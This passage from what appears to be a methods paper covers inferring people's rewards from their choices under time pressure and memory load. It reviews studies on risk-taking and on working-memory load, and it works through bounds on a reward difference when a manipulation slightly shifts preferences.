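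An observer using a standard soft-optimal model would misread these changes, because the model doesn't account for repetition. The observer might conclude that people in a hurry like familiar keys more, when they may be repeating choices to save time, since participants earned nothing if they missed the deadline. Trying an uncertain key is useful mainly for improving later choices, so exploring less may mean that a person is thinking less about the future, which is the effect the experimenter wants. To tell these possibilities apart, the observer needs a model that includes both a habit of repeating choices and the value of information.

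Evidence on how time pressure affects attitudes to risk is mixed. According to Wu and colleagues, several studies found that hurried people take more risks, while others found that they prefer a known payoff when they stand to gain and an uncertain one when they stand to lose. More recent modelling has challenged the finding that time pressure makes people seek risk.

*Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (Lin and Jia, 2023) is one of the studies that found more risk-taking. In it, 38 students had 1, 2 or 3 seconds to bet either 10 or 50 jiao (1 or 5 yuan). Both bets were equally likely to win or lose, and the students chose the larger one more often the less time they had. Each student faced the same two bets throughout, so the percentages alone cannot show whether time pressure changed their preferences or just made their choices more random. If they chose the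 larger bet less than half the time when unhurried, more random choices would also raise that share. The larger bet was also always on the right and all the students were right-handed, so some may simply have pressed the key under their quicker hand.

### Missed information, mood and missed deadlines

Load can also change choices by preventing people from taking in the options. Hinson, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice*, distinguish this from a change in how people weigh the information they have. Their 76 participants chose between sure amounts and gambles for hypothetical money, and answered a question about one of the options after each choice. While choosing, some had to remember five letters, some a pleasant word and some an unpleasant word. A control group had nothing to remember.

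Participants who had to remember letters took good gambles 17 percentage points less often than the control group. They also answered questions about the options less accurately, so they had probably missed or forgotten some of the odds and amounts. If someone mistakes a 67 per cent chance of winning for a 33 per cent chance, an observer who uses the true odds will think her preferences have changed when they have not. Assuming the wrong transition probabilities leads to the wrong reward in the same way. Asking participants after each choice what was on offer, as Hinson and colleagues did, lets the observer identify and set aside choices based on wrong information.

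The single words were easy to remember and didn't reliably affect the quality of choices or the answers to the questions, but they may have changed how people weighed gains and losses. People usually gambled more when the sure option was a loss than when it was a gain. With pleasant words, this difference appeared only in the second half of the experiment. With unpleasant words, it was present at first and then became unreliable. Each group had only about 19 people, so the pattern may be a coincidence, but neutral material is the safer choice for a memory task.

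If the unpleasantness of a deadline is the same whichever option the person chooses, it cancels from the comparison. If the deadline makes each second of planning more stressful, it raises the planning cost c, which the exclusion assumption allows. But people often lose the reward if they miss the deadline, as they did in the tasks used by Wu and colleagues and by Deck and Jahedi. Suppose that planning a route to a prize worth $2.50 makes a person miss the deadline one time in ten. The prize is then worth $0.25 less to her on average, even though she wants it as much as before. The observer has to include this risk in the transition probabilities to avoid mistaking it for a change in preference.

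### What remains if preferences shift a little

Few manipulations will leave preferences exactly unchanged, but an observer who can bound the change can still learn something. In the example with the near and far prizes, suppose a memory task multiplies the planning cost ck by a known factor q and changes the reward difference Δr by an unknown amount s.

The task may add noise as well, so the experimenter finds, as before, the amount of money that makes the person choose evenly. This gives the net advantage of the far option, A without the task and B with it:

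A = Δr − ck, B = Δr + s − qck.

Multiplying the first equation by q and subtracting the second removes the planning cost, which leaves

Δr = (qA − B + s)/(q − 1).

Suppose A is $0.50, the task doubles the planning cost, and B is −$0.50. If the exclusion assumption holds exactly, s is 0 and Δr is $1.50. If the task may have shifted the preference by up to $0.20 in either direction, Δr could be anywhere from $1.30 to $1.70.

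For comparison, the effect of 5.4 percentage points in Arkansas corresponds to about 0.2 in log-odds, or about $0.20 if β is 1 per dollar, as in the earlier example. This is only a rough guide, since the effect concerns gambles and not mazes, but it suggests that shifts of this size are worth considering.

How much a shift of $0.20 matters depends on how strongly the task affects planning. In every row of the next table, the true Δr is $1.50 and planning without the task costs $1.

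| Factor q by which the task raises the planning cost | B | Range for Δr if s is at most $0.20 either way | Shift at which the sign of Δr becomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$0.50 | $1.30 to $1.70 | $1.50 |
| 1.5 | $0.00 | $1.10 to $1.90 | $0.75 |
| 1.1 | $0.40 | −$0.50 to $3.50 | $0.15 |

If the task raises the planning cost by only a tenth, the observer can't even tell which option the person prefers. These ranges come from not knowing s, so observing more choices won't narrow them. Sampling error widens them further.

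Uncertainty about q, the factor by which the task multiplies the planning cost, also makes these ranges wider. If q is between 1.8 and 2.2, the first range grows to between $1.17 and $2.00. With a map of the route, the experimenter doesn't need to know q, because the map removes the planning cost. If the map itself changes Δr by at most $0.20, the range is $1.30 to $1.70.

Knowing the direction of the shift also helps. If the memory task can only make the far prize less attractive compared with the near one, s is negative or zero. Doubling the planning cost then puts Δr between $1.30 and $1.50.

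The experimenter can estimate s by offering the same two prizes with a guide who leads the way to either, so that neither needs planning. She again measures the far option's net advantage with and without the memory task. Suppose the advantage is $0.05 larger with the task, with a standard error of $0.07. The 95 per cent interval for s is then about −$0.09 to $0.19, and with q = 2 the range for Δr is $1.41 to $1.69. This calculation is valid only if the shift is the same with and without the guide. That would not hold, for example, for a person who enjoys finding her own way but loses that pleasure when she also has to remember digits.
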